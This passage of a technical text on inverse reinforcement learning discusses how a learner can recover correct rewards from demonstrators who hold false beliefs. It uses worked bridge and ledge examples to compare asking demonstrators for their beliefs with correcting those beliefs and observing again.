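A new environment can also create new misunderstandings. The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who knows this wanders at random, which shows that the open squares are equally good. A demonstrator who hasn't noticed the walls will head for a goal and get stuck, and the learner may conclude that the demonstrator likes the squares beside the wall.

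### Asking people what they expect

The simplest way to find out what the driver believes is to ask the driver how often the bridge is up. If the answer is half the time, the learner can use that figure in the backward pass of maximum-entropy IRL, where it does the planning, and the true odds in the forward pass. It then infers the correct waiting penalty of 4.

The driver's answer doesn't have to be exact. If it is 40% or 60%, the learner infers a penalty of 5 or 3.3, much better than the 20 it would infer from the true odds. Chan and colleagues likewise found that a rough model of a bias is often enough.

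The distortion is harder to remove when the probabilities are small. Suppose the true penalty for a fall from the ledge is 100 and the real risk is 1%, but the walker acts on a belief of 10%. A learner that assumes the walker knows the real risk infers a penalty of 1,054. If the learner uses the walker's reported belief instead, it infers 206 when the walker reports 5% and 47 when the walker reports 20%. Using the report removes most of the error but still leaves the estimate off by about a factor of two.

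Research on falling and swinging objects also found that people don't always act on the beliefs they report, so it would be safer to check the answer against some choices whose reward is known.

### Correcting the belief and watching again

Researchers can also tell the driver the true odds and observe a second set of trips. If bridge use rises from 31% to 65%, the false belief explains the earlier avoidance. If it stays at 31%, the driver either dislikes the bridge or doesn't believe the researchers.

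The learner should treat the trips from before and after the correction separately. Assuming the reward stayed the same, it can infer a waiting penalty of 4 from the later trips and then, using that penalty, infer the old belief of 50% from the earlier ones. Knowing the driver's earlier belief is useful if similar beliefs affect other recorded behaviour.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar approach to a different problem, in which demonstrators overlook some features of a task. The robot asks people for new demonstrations in which they pay attention to those features. It then fits one reward to the original and new demonstrations, but treats the new ones as more reliable evidence about the features it asked people to attend to. The method could probably be adapted to false beliefs by giving each set of demonstrations its own believed dynamics instead of its own reliability.

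Teaching people about a robot before they demonstrate may prevent some errors. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) cites evidence that robots learn better from people who understand how robots learn, and that visual cues and simple explanations can improve people's performance. This research supports the idea only indirectly, because it concerns beliefs about how a robot learns rather than beliefs about what its actions do.

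Shaheen and colleagues' experiment with Elfie gives more direct evidence that such information changes people's feedback, but the information should be worded neutrally so that the wording doesn't change the reward too.

A correction may only partly work. If the driver hears that the bridge is up 10% of the time but lowers the believed figure only from 50% to 30%, bridge use rises to 48%. A learner that assumes the driver now believes the true figure will infer a waiting penalty of 12. Asking the driver again after the correction would reveal the 30% belief, and using that belief to model the driver's planning gives the right penalty of 4.
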